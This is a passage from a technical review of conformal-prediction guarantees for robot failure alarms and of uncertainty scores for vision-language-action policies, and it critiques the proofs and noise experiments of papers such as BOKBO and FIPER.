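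Römer and colleagues' band avoids this by letting the threshold vary over time. They use part of the calibration set to compute the average score μ(t) at each time t. For each remaining rollout, they divide the deviation from μ(t) by a chosen scale s(t) at each time and take the largest result. Applying the usual ranking rule to these values gives a constant k, and the threshold is μ(t) + k × s(t). If k × s(t) is 1 throughout, the threshold in the example is 2 during the movement and 6 during the grasp, so the rise to 4 during the movement triggers an alarm. The band works best if successful rollouts reach each stage at similar times. A robot that grasps the bottle on its second attempt may trigger a false alarm.

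FIPER raises an alarm only when action-chunk entropy and a score for unfamiliar observations are both too high. This combined alarm can't go off more often than an alarm based on either score alone, so its false-alarm rate is also at most alpha, even if the scores are related. If one high score were enough to raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate could be as high as twice alpha.

However, FIPER's best results come from a threshold that Proposition 1 doesn't cover. Like the band, this threshold varies over time, but Römer and colleagues set it separately at each time step, without accounting for the number of chances to exceed it across the run. It caught 91% of failures and gave false alarms in 35% of successes. The band caught 72% of failures, with false alarms in 16% of successes, and the constant threshold caught 59%, with false alarms in 13%. These figures are averages over ten target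 false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, so even the two thresholds that Proposition 1 covers had false-alarm rates above the average target of 5.5%.

Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to test rollouts with changed objects or starting positions, which the proposition excludes. They also used the same rollouts to train the observation score and to calibrate it, although the proof requires separate ones. They suggest that using separate rollouts might help.

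### Missed alarms

A guarantee against missed alarms requires calibration on unsafe cases. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a driver-warning system and a grasping robot. Its score predicts how safe a situation will be, for instance from the expected distance to the nearest car. The software ranks a new situation among the recorded unsafe ones and warns unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of them. It then misses at most a fraction alpha of the situations that would become unsafe without a warning.

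This guarantee also holds for any score. When Luo and colleagues used worse scores, the rate of missed dangers didn't rise, but there were more false alarms.

Too few unsafe recordings also lead to unnecessary warnings. Luo and colleagues prove that with T unsafe recordings, no rule based only on the ranking can guarantee a miss rate of alpha and keep the false-alarm rate below 1 − (T + 1) × alpha. With ten recordings and alpha = 0.01, at least 89% of safe situations would trigger a warning, however good the score. They find that about 30 unsafe recordings are enough for a useful system with alpha = 0.05.

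The guarantee applies to each new situation separately, so misses can cluster. Two moments from the same drive resemble each other, even if each is exchangeable with calibration moments from other drives. A 5% miss rate could mean scattered misses, or that one robot in twenty misses every danger it meets on a given day. Luo and colleagues consider clustering less of a concern for an individual driver than for a company with a large fleet. They found that misses weren't highly correlated in two driving datasets.

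### Conformal risk control

An engineer may instead want to cap how often the robot executes an action that breaks a safety limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal calibration to this kind of target by limiting the average of a loss, a number that measures how bad an outcome is.

In this case, the robot executes an action if its score is at most t and otherwise abstains. Let L_i(t) be 1 if the robot would execute recorded action i at threshold t and the action causes a violation, and 0 otherwise. Raising t can only add executions, so it never lowers any L_i(t). The software picks the highest t for which

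(L_1(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

The "+ 1" in the numerator counts the new action as a violation because its outcome is unknown. With 99 recorded actions and alpha = 0.05, the condition permits four executed violations. The robot therefore executes only actions that score below the fifth-lowest-scoring recorded violation.

We can prove the bound by supposing that the new action's outcome is also known. We define t* as the highest threshold at which the losses of all n + 1 actions total at most alpha × (n + 1). The order of the actions doesn't affect t*, and exchangeability makes the new action equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at t* is therefore the total divided by n + 1, which is at most alpha. The software's threshold can't be higher than t*, because the software calculates it using the largest possible loss for the new action. Since a lower threshold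 never increases the loss, the expected loss at the software's threshold is also at most alpha.

The same proof works for graded losses, such as the share of a tumour that a model misses in an image. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on gut polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the target.

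The last step of the proof fails if lowering the threshold can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be almost as large as the maximum loss, whatever the target.

### The bound on executed actions in BOKBO

Singh and colleagues use conformal risk control to decide whether a robot should execute its chosen action or abstain. Their Theorem 1 states that the probability of a violation, given that the robot executes the action, is at most alpha. The standard argument instead bounds the probability that the robot executes the action and it causes a violation. This joint probability counts abstentions in the denominator, and the conditional one doesn't:

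Pr(violation | executed) = Pr(executed and violation) / Pr(executed).

A joint bound of 0.05 permits up to 50 executed violations in 1,000 decisions. Those 50 would be 6.25% of executed actions if the robot executes 800, and 16.7% if it executes 300. The more often the robot abstains, the more loosely the joint bound limits the violation rate among executed actions.

The proof in the paper's appendix cites the standard argument and then states the conditional probability without deriving it from that argument. No derivation is possible, because the theorem is false as stated. It places no condition on the quality of the score, so it would have to hold even for random scores. In the main BOKBO experiment, 8.6% of actions caused violations without abstention. With random scores and a large calibration set, the method would execute about 58% of actions, which keeps the joint rate of execution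 and violation at 5%. But random abstention doesn't make the executed actions safer, so 8.6% of them would still cause violations.

Singh and colleagues justify using conformal risk control by stating that the executed-violation rate is monotone in the threshold, meaning that it moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. That is true of the joint rate (the share of all actions that are executed and cause a violation) but not of the conditional rate (the share of executed actions that cause a violation). Suppose the lowest-scoring of ten actions causes a violation and the other nine are safe. Raising the threshold so that all ten are executed, instead of only the lowest-scoring one, lowers the conditional rate from 100% to 10%.

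The printed threshold formula has a separate error. It takes the infimum, or lowest value, of all thresholds that meet the condition. With enough calibration cases, a threshold below every score always meets the condition, because the robot then executes nothing. The formula therefore makes the robot abstain every time. Angelopoulos and colleagues also take an infimum, but in their notation a larger value is more cautious. Singh and colleagues seem to have meant the largest threshold that meets the condition, and they must have used something like it in their software, since their robot executed about 80% of its actions.

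With the threshold corrected, the method guarantees a joint violation rate of at most 5%, which allows a rate of up to 6.25% among executed actions when 80% of actions are executed. Singh and colleagues measured lower violation rates. Those measurements remain valid, but Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee the same rates for new decisions. Their report that the conditional bound "holds" on 86% of random splits is also a measurement rather than a guarantee, because a bound on an average doesn't determine how many splits will stay below it.

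The proof also assumes that all decisions are independent, although the 1,250 decisions came from 250 test settings, an average of five per setting. Singh and colleagues randomly assigned individual decisions to training, calibration and testing. This makes the calibration and test decisions comparable, but decisions from one setting can appear in both sets, so the result is weaker evidence about a robot in a new setting.

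### Bounds that allow for abstention

Calibrating only on recorded actions that the robot would have executed breaks exchangeability between those actions and a new one if the software computed the execution threshold from the recordings. The recorded actions then affected the threshold, and therefore which of them were selected, while the new action had no influence on it.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, solve this by computing the selection threshold from the recordings and the new case together, treating all of them alike. They then apply conformal risk control to the selected cases, which bounds the average loss among them. The software has to repeat the calculation for every new case.

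The method also needs a second setting that can only reduce the loss on the selected cases. In the experiments with image classifiers, this setting controls how many labels the model may list for an image. A robot that either executes an action or stops has no such setting, so it would need something like an adjustable limit on grip force, and lowering that limit must never cause a violation.

Their printed rule also has a rounding error. It rounds the permitted number of losses up, but the proof requires rounding down. With 20 selected cases and alpha = 0.05, the rule permits one loss, so the risk can reach 2/21, or 9.5%.

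A second version of the method avoids the repeated calculation by bounding the two parts of the fraction separately. It computes a lower confidence limit for the execution rate and an upper confidence limit for the joint rate, and requires the upper limit to be at most alpha times the lower one. This validly turns a joint bound into a conditional one, but it needs a lot of data.

For example, with BOKBO's 375 calibration decisions, an execution rate of 80% and a confidence of 90%, the lower limit for the execution rate is 73%. With alpha = 0.05, the upper limit for the joint rate must therefore be at most 3.65% to pass the check. But the statistical margin on the joint rate alone is 7 percentage points, so the robot would fail even if none of its executed actions had caused a violation. It would need about 1,270 calibration decisions with no executed violations to pass.

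*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) avoids the fraction by giving each decision a value. An abstention counts as 0 and an executed action as its loss minus alpha. With alpha = 0.05, an executed violation counts as +0.95 and a safe execution as −0.05, so it takes 19 safe executions to offset one violation. If the true average of these values is zero or less, at most 5% of executed actions cause violations.

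The software tests a list of candidate thresholds fixed in advance and keeps those whose average is below zero by a sufficient statistical margin. It also requires the execution rate to be above a chosen minimum, since a robot that almost never acts isn't useful. From the remaining thresholds, it picks the one with the best guaranteed balance between the value of acting and the penalty for abstaining. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that. The average doesn't have to consistently rise or fall with the threshold, so the method also works for losses that the proof of conformal risk control doesn't cover.

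Basing the margin on how much the values vary reduces the data needed, but the requirement is still large. Suppose there are 20 candidate thresholds, the robot executes 80% of its actions, 3% of those cause violations and the engineer wants 90% confidence. Certifying a 5% limit then takes about 4,000 calibration decisions by Yu and Liu's formula. Their tests used image models, with up to 33,000 images for certification. The extra data lets the engineer certify the particular threshold in use at a chosen confidence level, rather than only an average over calibration sets.

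Two other extensions address losses that can both rise and fall as a setting changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies on the chosen setting being stable when one case is left out of the data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires a calibration set that is large compared with the number of candidate settings. Yu and Liu note that both target the average loss over all cases, so neither directly provides their joint guarantee for the selected cases.

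### Separate thresholds for each task

When a bound applies to the average violation rate over all tasks, the rate for one task can be much higher. Suppose a robot performs ten tasks equally often. It executes a violating action at 20% of decisions in the ketchup task and 3.3% in the others, so the overall rate is 5%. If the robot later spends half its time on the ketchup task, the overall rate rises to 11.7%, even though the rate for each task stays the same.

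*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in language models that could decline to answer questions. When the mix of question groups shifted, errors under a single threshold exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials.

Mondrian calibration computes a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's recordings. Singh and colleagues use it for their ten tasks, with about 38 calibration decisions per task. With so few, alpha = 0.05 allows no executed violations in calibration, because even one gives (1 + 1)/39, which is above 0.05. Each task's threshold therefore depends on a single recording, the lowest-scoring violation.

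Theorem 2 repeats the error of Theorem 1 within each task, where the error can matter more. In the paper's breakdown by task, the robot abstained on 59% of the tomato sauce decisions. At that rate, a joint bound of 5% allows violations in up to 12% of the executed actions.

Having many groups also makes it more likely that at least one threshold is bad by chance. If an engineer certifies ten tasks independently at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can be as high as 40%. To account for this, Salem and colleagues divide the permitted error probability by the number of groups and leave out groups with fewer than 30 examples. In their two main comparisons, the percentage of questions answered was 22 to 37 points lower with the full method than with a single threshold.

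### How many recordings a guarantee needs

For a target of alpha, all the conformal methods above need at least 1/alpha − 1 calibration cases of the relevant kind, which is why a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 rollouts. With fewer cases, an alarm calibrated on unsafe cases always sounds, and under conformal risk control the robot never executes anything.

Römer and colleagues had 50 calibration rollouts for each simulated task but only ten for each of the two physical tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. They averaged their results over ten levels (1 − alpha), from 0.90 to 0.99. The table shows at which of these levels the ranking rule gives a finite threshold, assuming the band uses half of the rollouts to compute the average score.

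| Threshold | Rollouts left for ranking | Levels with a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, simulated task | 50 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Band, simulated task | 25 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Constant, physical task | 10 | 0.90 only |
| Band, physical task | 5 | none |

Römer and colleagues' appendix gives the correct ranking rule for the constant threshold, but their main text describes an ordinary quantile of the recorded scores. That quantile is always finite, but it doesn't guarantee the chosen false-alarm rate at every level. If the threshold is no higher than the largest of ten recorded scores, a new successful rollout's score has at least a 1/11 (9.1%) chance of exceeding it, barring ties. Ten rollouts are therefore too few to guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate with a finite threshold.

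Two further reasons keep the guarantee from applying to FIPER's reported results on physical robots, so those results have to be judged as experimental evidence. First, the best version of FIPER used the time-varying threshold that the proposition excludes. According to the appendix, FIPER computes this threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each time step, as if they followed a bell curve, so the threshold is finite with any number of rollouts. Second, all 20 test rollouts in each physical task had altered starting conditions, so none came from the distribution that the proposition assumes.

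### When conditions change after calibration

A bound on false alarms holds as long as successful rollouts score as they did during calibration. If new lighting raises every score, false alarms become more frequent, and the operator will notice. If it lowers every score, the bound still holds, but the alarm misses more failures.

A bound on missed alarms depends on the scores that unsafe situations receive. A new hazard that doesn't affect the score, such as a fragile glass in place of a plastic bottle, can push the miss rate above alpha with no visible sign until a failure occurs.

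Both bounds still hold if unsafe situations become more or less common, as long as the scores within each kind of situation stay the same, but the bounds on executed violations may not. If violating actions become twice as common, a joint rate of 5% becomes 10%, even though the score separates safe from unsafe actions as well as before.

Singh and colleagues tested several changes, including raising the action noise above the range used in calibration. With the added noise, the median violation rate among executed actions rose from 2.7% to 8.7%. The abstention rule also let the robot execute 84% of its actions, up from 78%, even though the actions had become more dangerous.

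A monitored robot behaves exactly like an unmonitored one until the first alarm in a rollout, so monitoring doesn't affect a guarantee about that alarm. If a person then moves the bottle and the robot continues, its later decisions may be made in situations that never occurred in calibration. A guarantee for individual decisions therefore needs calibration data that include such interventions. Updating the policy also ends the guarantee, because the proofs assume that the trained model stays fixed, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states explicitly.

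*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* corrects for known changes with importance weighting, which gives more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. The engineer has to know or estimate how much more common they are, and weighting does not help with kinds of scenes missing from the recordings. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) relaxes the exchangeability assumption, but Yu and Liu note that its guarantee also covers the average loss over all cases, not the loss among accepted ones.

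The remaining option is to recalibrate. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because most of their experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples. For a robot arm, that could mean recording about 50 crushed or dropped objects after every change of conditions.

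## An experiment that varies the action noise

A conformal threshold can be set for any score, so calibrating a score doesn't test whether it responds to the policy's uncertainty. In the BOKBO paper, Singh and colleagues tested two scores that take little compute by varying the amount of noise used to generate the candidate actions. Both scores tracked the amount of noise almost perfectly and had almost no relation to safety violations. They conclude that such scores "measure the perturbation, not the policy's uncertainty".

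For the disagreement score, that conclusion follows from a few lines of algebra and doesn't require a robot experiment. The claim that the noise itself is unrelated to violations is empirical, and the paper's own figures partly contradict it.

### The set-up and the main result

Most of the experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) built in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* by retraining the older OpenVLA to output a chunk of eight actions at once, one per timestep. Each action has seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The network computes these numbers directly instead of choosing tokens, so the same observation always gives the same chunk. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the same public version of the policy in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* and note that repeated samples from it would have zero disagreement.

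Any variety among the candidates therefore has to come from outside the policy. Singh and colleagues made eight candidates, each by adding Gaussian noise to the policy's chunk, a0. They varied the standard deviation, sigma, from 0.02 to 0.20. On Kim and colleagues' action scale, which runs from −1 to 1, a sigma of 0.20 is a tenth of the full range.

The main tasks came from a set named "libero_object_temp_x0.1" in LIBERO-PRO's version of LIBERO-Object. In the developers' guide, Zhou and colleagues explain that "x0.1" is a shift of the object along one axis of the table, and *RageVLA* (2026) gives the distance as 7 centimetres. Changing x0.1 to x0.2 only moves the object another 7 centimetres. Singh and colleagues call this change a "temperature shift", but it is unrelated to sampling temperature.

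The experiment used two scores that need no training. The confidence proxy uses the log-probability of an action under the base policy, and the disagreement score uses the distances between pairs of candidates. The experiment measured the Spearman correlation (a comparison of two rankings) of each score with sigma and with safety violations, which are contact forces above the object's limit.

| Score | Correlation with sigma | Correlation with violations |
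|---|---|---|
| Confidence proxy | 0.981 | −0.053 |
| Disagreement | 0.984 | −0.007 |

The confidence proxy's correlation with sigma was also consistent across 50 experimental settings, ranging from 0.962 at the 5th percentile to 0.993 at the 95th. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0-FAST, a policy that generates action tokens one after another. The correlations with sigma were within 0.005 of the first results, and the largest correlation with violations was −0.041.

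### Why the observation cancels out

Candidate i is a_i = a0 + σz_i, where z_i is a list of 56 random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution (eight timesteps of seven numbers). The difference between two candidates is

a_i − a_j = (a0 + σz_i) − (a0 + σz_j) = σ(z_i − z_j).

The base action a0 was the only term that depended on the camera images, the instruction or the trained network. It has dropped out, leaving only sigma and the random draws.

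At each timestep, the difference between the two samples in a pair consists of seven Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and its expected length is 3.61σ. Summing these lengths over eight timesteps gives an expected distance of 28.9σ for the pair. That is 1.4 when σ is 0.05 and 5.8 when σ is 0.20, whether the ketchup bottle stands in its usual place, lies on its side or is missing from the scene. Measuring one distance across all 56 numbers would give about 10.5σ, which ranks the decisions the same way.

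Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and the average over those pairs typically varies by only about 4% from one set of draws to the next, so scores at sigma 0.15 and 0.20 almost never overlap. Even so, the Spearman correlation can't reach 1, because scores differ slightly within a noise level while sigma doesn't. The highest possible value would be about 0.980 with five equally common levels and about 0.986 with six. The reported 0.984 is what one would expect from a score that depends only on sigma and a little random variation.

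The spread could still depend slightly on the observation if the software cuts off action values beyond −1 and 1. Noise then has less effect on values already near a limit, such as the command for a fully closed gripper. The spread would depend only on how close a0 is to the limits, which isn't a measure of uncertainty.

The confidence proxy takes one more step, because OpenVLA-OFT doesn't output probabilities. Its log-probability has to come from a distribution that the researcher places around the policy's output. With a Gaussian of fixed width s centred on a0, a candidate's log-probability is

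log p(a_i) = C − ‖a_i − a0‖² / (2s²) = C − σ²‖z_i‖² / (2s²),

where C is a constant. The base action cancels again. The average of ‖z_i‖² is 56, so the log-probability falls by 28σ²/s² on average, in every scene. Setting the width to sigma itself doesn't help. The average log-probability then equals a constant minus 56 log σ, which also falls as sigma rises and also leaves out the scene.

This second derivation holds only if the distribution has the same shape in every scene. A policy with real token probabilities might spread them widely in one scene and concentrate them in another, and the same noise would then lower the probability more in the second scene. π0-FAST has such probabilities, yet its confidence proxy followed sigma just as closely. Either Singh and colleagues used a centred formula for both policies, or the added noise was large enough to hide any effect of the token probabilities.

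### What the experiment adds to the algebra

The correlation of 0.984 for the disagreement score confirms that the software implemented the formula correctly. The replication on π0-FAST doesn't add independent support, because changing the policy changes only a0, which cancels. Any policy would therefore give the same result, even one that didn't use camera images.

Algebra doesn't determine the correlation with violations, which depends on how often a noisy grasp squeezes a bottle too hard. The disagreement score is nearly a copy of sigma, so its correlation of −0.007 with violations is in effect the correlation between sigma and violations. It shows that changing the noise within the tested range did little to the ranking of safe and unsafe decisions. The result doesn't show whether a policy's own uncertainty predicts violations, because no part of the score measured that uncertainty.

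The experiment is still a useful warning because the mistake is easy to make. A team that adds noise to create candidate actions may well compute their spread at each decision. The spread varies from one decision to the next and looks like a measure of doubt. If the team calibrated an alarm on data from five equally common noise levels and accepted a 10% false alarm rate, the alarm would sound on about half of the decisions at the highest level and on almost none at the others. With a single noise level, the alarm would sound at random.

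### One noise level at a time

Singh and colleagues pooled decisions made at noise levels (sigma) that varied tenfold. Such pooling produces a high correlation between a score and sigma, even if the score detects danger perfectly.

Suppose a score equals sigma in a safe scene and 1.2 times sigma in a dangerous one. At sigma levels of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the dangerous scene scores 0.024, 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. The dangerous scene always scores higher than the safe one at the same noise level. But across all ten values, the score's rank correlation is 0.985 with sigma and only 0.17 with danger. In a table of pooled correlations, this score would look much like the ones that Singh and colleagues rejected.

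A robot in use would normally have a fixed sigma, so the more relevant test is whether the score separates safe from unsafe decisions at that setting. The correlation with sigma would be undefined in that test because sigma doesn't vary. For disagreement from added noise, it follows from the algebra that the remaining 4% of variation comes from the random draws, and its expected AUROC for telling dangerous scenes from safe ones is 0.5. The confidence proxy, and any score that uses the network's own probabilities, would still need to be analyzed.

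### Does the noise level affect safety?

Singh and colleagues calibrated the full BOKBO system, which uses a learned violation predictor to decide when to abstain, on action noise (sigma) from 0.02 to 0.20 and then tested it at higher values. The test suggests that sigma does affect violations, although Singh and colleagues treat it as irrelevant to them.

| Sigma | Median violation rate among executed actions |
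|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.4% |
| 0.21 | 5.4% |
| 0.22 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 11.2% |

Raising the noise by half, from 0.20 to 0.30, multiplied the violation rate by about two and a half. Part of the rise could come from the predictor, which was not trained on such noisy candidates and may have been inaccurate on them. But unless the predictor did worse than chance, the violation rate without it at a sigma of 0.30 would have been at least the 11.2% in the table, compared with 8.6% for the calibrated range without abstention.

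The same effect may also occur inside the range. The rate at 0.20, the noisiest calibrated level, was 4.4%, compared with a median of 2.7% for the main test across the range.

The correlation can be near zero despite this because violations are rare, and the Spearman correlation between a score and a rare event is small even when the effect matters. If the violation rate doubled from 5.7% to 11.5% in equal steps over five noise levels, the correlation would be only about 0.07. If the rate rose by half, from 6.9% to 10.3%, it would be about 0.04. Singh and colleagues' larger data set has 1,250 decisions. Even if these were all independent, the standard error would be about 0.03, which is too large to reliably distinguish the second case from no effect. A rank correlation also misses effects that change direction. For example, a little noise might make the gripper hit a bottle off-centre, while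 more noise might make it miss the bottle and touch nothing.

Other evidence suggests that noise of this size is harmful. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the actions of several policies on LIBERO. With noise of 0.05, or 2.5% of the permitted maximum by their measure, the success rate of π0 fell to 52.4%. At 0.1 the policy failed completely. They found that policies tolerated disturbances to actions less well than disturbances to camera images or instructions. They suggest that one bad action takes the robot into situations missing from its training data, where it makes further errors.

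Guo and colleagues measured task success, not contact force, so their result doesn't give a violation rate. It is still hard to reconcile with BOKBO, where the robot succeeded in 68% of cases without abstention under noise of up to 0.20. Choosing the best of eight candidates may remove much of the harm from the noise, and the two groups may have scaled or applied the noise differently. An experiment that reported raw violation and success rates at each sigma, without abstention, would show how much the noise matters.

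If sigma does matter, the disagreement score has one use, which is detecting noise above the calibrated range. At a sigma of 0.25, the expected distance between a pair of sampled actions is 7.2, compared with 5.8 at the top of that range. An alarm calibrated on the lower noise levels would go off at nearly every decision in the test where BOKBO's violation rate exceeded its 5% target. But the engineer chooses sigma, so software can check it without sampling any actions.

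### Changing the token temperature instead

Singh and colleagues also created candidates by drawing tokens from the policy's own probabilities at different temperatures. This test can't have used the released OpenVLA-OFT model, which has no token probabilities. It needs a policy such as π0-FAST, or a version of OpenVLA-OFT with discrete tokens like the one Kim and colleagues trained for comparison. The BOKBO appendix wrongly describes OpenVLA-OFT as sampling tokens and π0-FAST as using flow matching.

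With temperature sampling, the correlation with the setting fell from 0.981 to 0.412 for the confidence proxy and from 0.984 to 0.396 for disagreement. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variation in each score's ranking associated with the setting fell from about 96% to about 16%. The correlations with violations strengthened to −0.247 for the confidence proxy and −0.198 for disagreement.

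The observation no longer cancels, because the effect of a change in temperature depends on the network's probabilities. Suppose a token determines which of two grasps the robot uses. The policy gives the grasps probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 in a familiar scene, and 0.6 and 0.4 in an ambiguous one. The table shows how often two independent samples would give different grasps.

| Temperature | Familiar scene | Ambiguous scene |
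|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 48% |
| 2 | 6% | 49% |

Doubling the temperature multiplies the disagreement in the familiar scene by thirty, but the familiar scene at the higher temperature still has far less disagreement than the ambiguous one at the lower temperature. Temperature mostly shifts scores within a scene, and the scene determines the ranking, whereas the noise setting determined it when noise was added.

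The temperature itself probably doesn't explain all of the new correlation with violations, even if hotter sampling produces wilder actions. If the scores were related to violations only through temperature, the temperature would have to correlate with violations at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 to produce the reported figures. That is stronger than the 0.380 that Singh and colleagues report for a predictor trained specifically to recognise violations. Some of the signal must therefore come from the policy's probabilities. Pooling across temperatures may understate that part, as it did in the made-up example, so an analysis at one fixed temperature would be useful here too.

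The spread may still be aleatoric, but the score now responds to something the network learned.

### The direction of the correlations

A useful uncertainty score should correlate positively with violations. Every correlation with violations that Singh and colleagues report is negative. Their learned predictor has a correlation of −0.380, even though they trained it on violations and the robot executes an action only when the predictor's score is low.

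The sign of each correlation determines whether the corresponding AUROC is above or below 0.5. For an event with frequency p, the Spearman correlation equals √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − 0.5). At the main experiment's violation rate of 8.6%, the first factor is 0.97.

| Score | Reported correlation with violations | AUROC with the sign as printed | AUROC with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence proxy, added noise | −0.053 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
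| Disagreement, added noise | −0.007 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Confidence proxy, temperature | −0.247 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Disagreement, temperature | −0.198 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Learned predictor, added noise | −0.380 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The printed sign can't be right for the learned predictor. An AUROC of 0.11 would mean that the predictor scores violations as safer than ordinary actions about nine times out of ten, so abstaining based on its scores would raise the violation rate. In the experiment, abstention instead lowered the rate from 8.6% to about 3%.

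The simplest explanation is that Singh and colleagues correlated all the scores with safe outcomes instead of violations. In that case, the temperature-based scores would correlate with violations in the right direction, and their AUROCs would be about 0.70 and 0.75 if violations were as common in that test. This explanation also fits their statement that policy-based sampling partly mitigates the problem.

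But the error might affect only the learned predictor, for example if Singh and colleagues entered its output as a predicted probability of safety. The temperature results would then mean that high disagreement goes with safer actions, and an alarm on high disagreement would mostly stop the wrong actions. The two low-compute scores rise with sigma and temperature, whereas confidence would fall as noise rises. This rules out another simple explanation, that these scores measure confidence and so should be low before a violation. Until Singh and colleagues publish the labels or the AUROCs, the temperature test shows that the scores contain some information about violations, but not whether an alarm should trigger on high or low values.

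### Noise fitted to the policy's own samples

Two of BOKBO's motivating examples, RoboMonkey and MG-Select, don't add noise of a fixed size. MG-Select samples from token probabilities, so the temperature results are the relevant ones for it. RoboMonkey (Kwok et al.) fits a Gaussian to a few actions sampled from the policy, then draws its candidates from that Gaussian.

The fitted mean cancels out of the difference between two candidates, as a0 did, but the fitted width remains and varies with the policy's samples. The argument that disagreement is independent of the scene therefore doesn't apply to RoboMonkey.

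The spread of the fitted Gaussian is still a poor measure of the policy's uncertainty. In one analysis, Kwok and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to only four samples. A standard deviation estimated from four Gaussian samples is typically off by about 40% in a single coordinate, and drawing thousands of candidates from the fitted distribution doesn't reduce that error. A disagreement score is better computed from the original samples, since the later candidates add only random variation. The original samples also show disagreement about the gripper, such as a three-to-one split over whether to close it. RoboMonkey's majority vote removes that disagreement from the candidates.

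The method also can't run unchanged on the released OpenVLA-OFT. Every initial sample would be identical, so the fitted Gaussian would have zero width and all the candidates would be the same. The experimenter has to choose a noise level because the model doesn't supply one, so BOKBO's test ended up measuring the effect of that choice.

Adding noise to generate candidate actions can help find better ones, even when the candidates' spread carries no information and is no use as a warning signal. Kwok and colleagues took 1,000 recorded situations and assumed a perfect judge that always picks the candidate closest to the demonstrated action. With more than 100 candidates drawn uniformly at random, the chosen action was closer to the demonstrated one than OpenVLA's most probable action was. Those random candidates have the same expected spread in every scene. Candidates drawn from a fitted Gaussian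 did almost as well as ones drawn directly from the policy, and on the real system they cut the time for sampling and checking 16 candidates by 41%, to about 650 milliseconds.

### Replications and related tests

All the BOKBO experiments were run in simulation, with two policies and one family of benchmarks. The correlations with violations depend on that setup, although the algebra doesn't. On a physical robot, the relation between noise and contact force could differ, because real grippers and bottles bend and slip in ways the simulator only approximates.

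Repeating the experiments exactly would also require files from Singh and colleagues. They report a second benchmark, "libero_spatial_temp_x0.1", but according to *RageVLA*, the LIBERO-PRO release has graded object shifts only for LIBERO-Object. By early December 2026, no other group appeared to have published a replication of the noise experiment or a reply to it.

Li and colleagues ran the closest later test on the same policy. They compared three ways of making OpenVLA-OFT's actions vary: rewording the instruction, slightly altering the camera images, and adding noise to the internal activations. The variation passed through the network, so the disagreement between actions still depended on the observation. They kept each alteration fixed for a whole rollout to avoid measuring mainly their own random draws.

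The amount of disagreement still depended heavily on the method, with altered images producing about four times as much as reworded instructions. But the disagreement from altered images predicted task failure no better than chance (AUROC 0.51) over the first five decisions of 500 rollouts with an unfamiliar mug in the scene. The disagreement from reworded instructions predicted failure weakly but detectably (AUROC 0.60). Passing the variation through the network is therefore not enough to make a score useful, and a large spread can come from a strong disturbance rather than an uncertain policy.

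Two other papers from 2026 use methods that separate the sources of variation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* measures disagreement between two policies, and treats scores from a single policy, such as action-chunk entropy, as mainly reflecting the spread of that policy's own predictions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* gives every altered copy of a policy the same starting noise, so differences between the copies' actions come from their weights, not from separate noise draws.

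## Estimates that vary the model and hold the action noise fixed

Several methods from 2026 compare two or more models on the same observation to measure directly how different a policy's actions would have been if training had gone slightly differently. Repeated samples from one trained policy show only how varied that policy's actions are.

Suppose a team trains policies A and B on the same demonstrations to carry a cup past an obstacle. In a familiar scene, each goes left in half of its samples. In an unfamiliar scene, A goes left in 99% of its samples and B goes right in 99%.

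| Measure | Familiar scene | Unfamiliar scene |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each policy's own samples | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between A and B | 0 | 4.50 |

The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the sum of p log(p/q) over the options. In the unfamiliar scene, this is 0.99 × log 99 − 0.01 × log 99. KL divergence is high only in that scene. Entropy is wrongly higher in the familiar scene, as the variance of one policy's samples was in the earlier gripper example.

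The two models also have to start from the same random noise when their outputs are compared. If each used its own noise in the familiar scene, one chunk from A and one from B would go around opposite sides of the obstacle half of the time. If the routes are 20 centimetres apart, the average distance between the chunks would be about 10 centimetres, even though the policies are identical.

### Velocity-field disagreement

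Römer and colleagues (2026) vary the model and hold the action noise fixed in flow-based policies, using a score called velocity-field disagreement (VFD). They start from the entropy identity, in which epistemic uncertainty is the average KL divergence from each model to the pool of all models. Because the pool is awkward to work with, they instead use the average KL divergence over all pairs of models, which is always at least as large.

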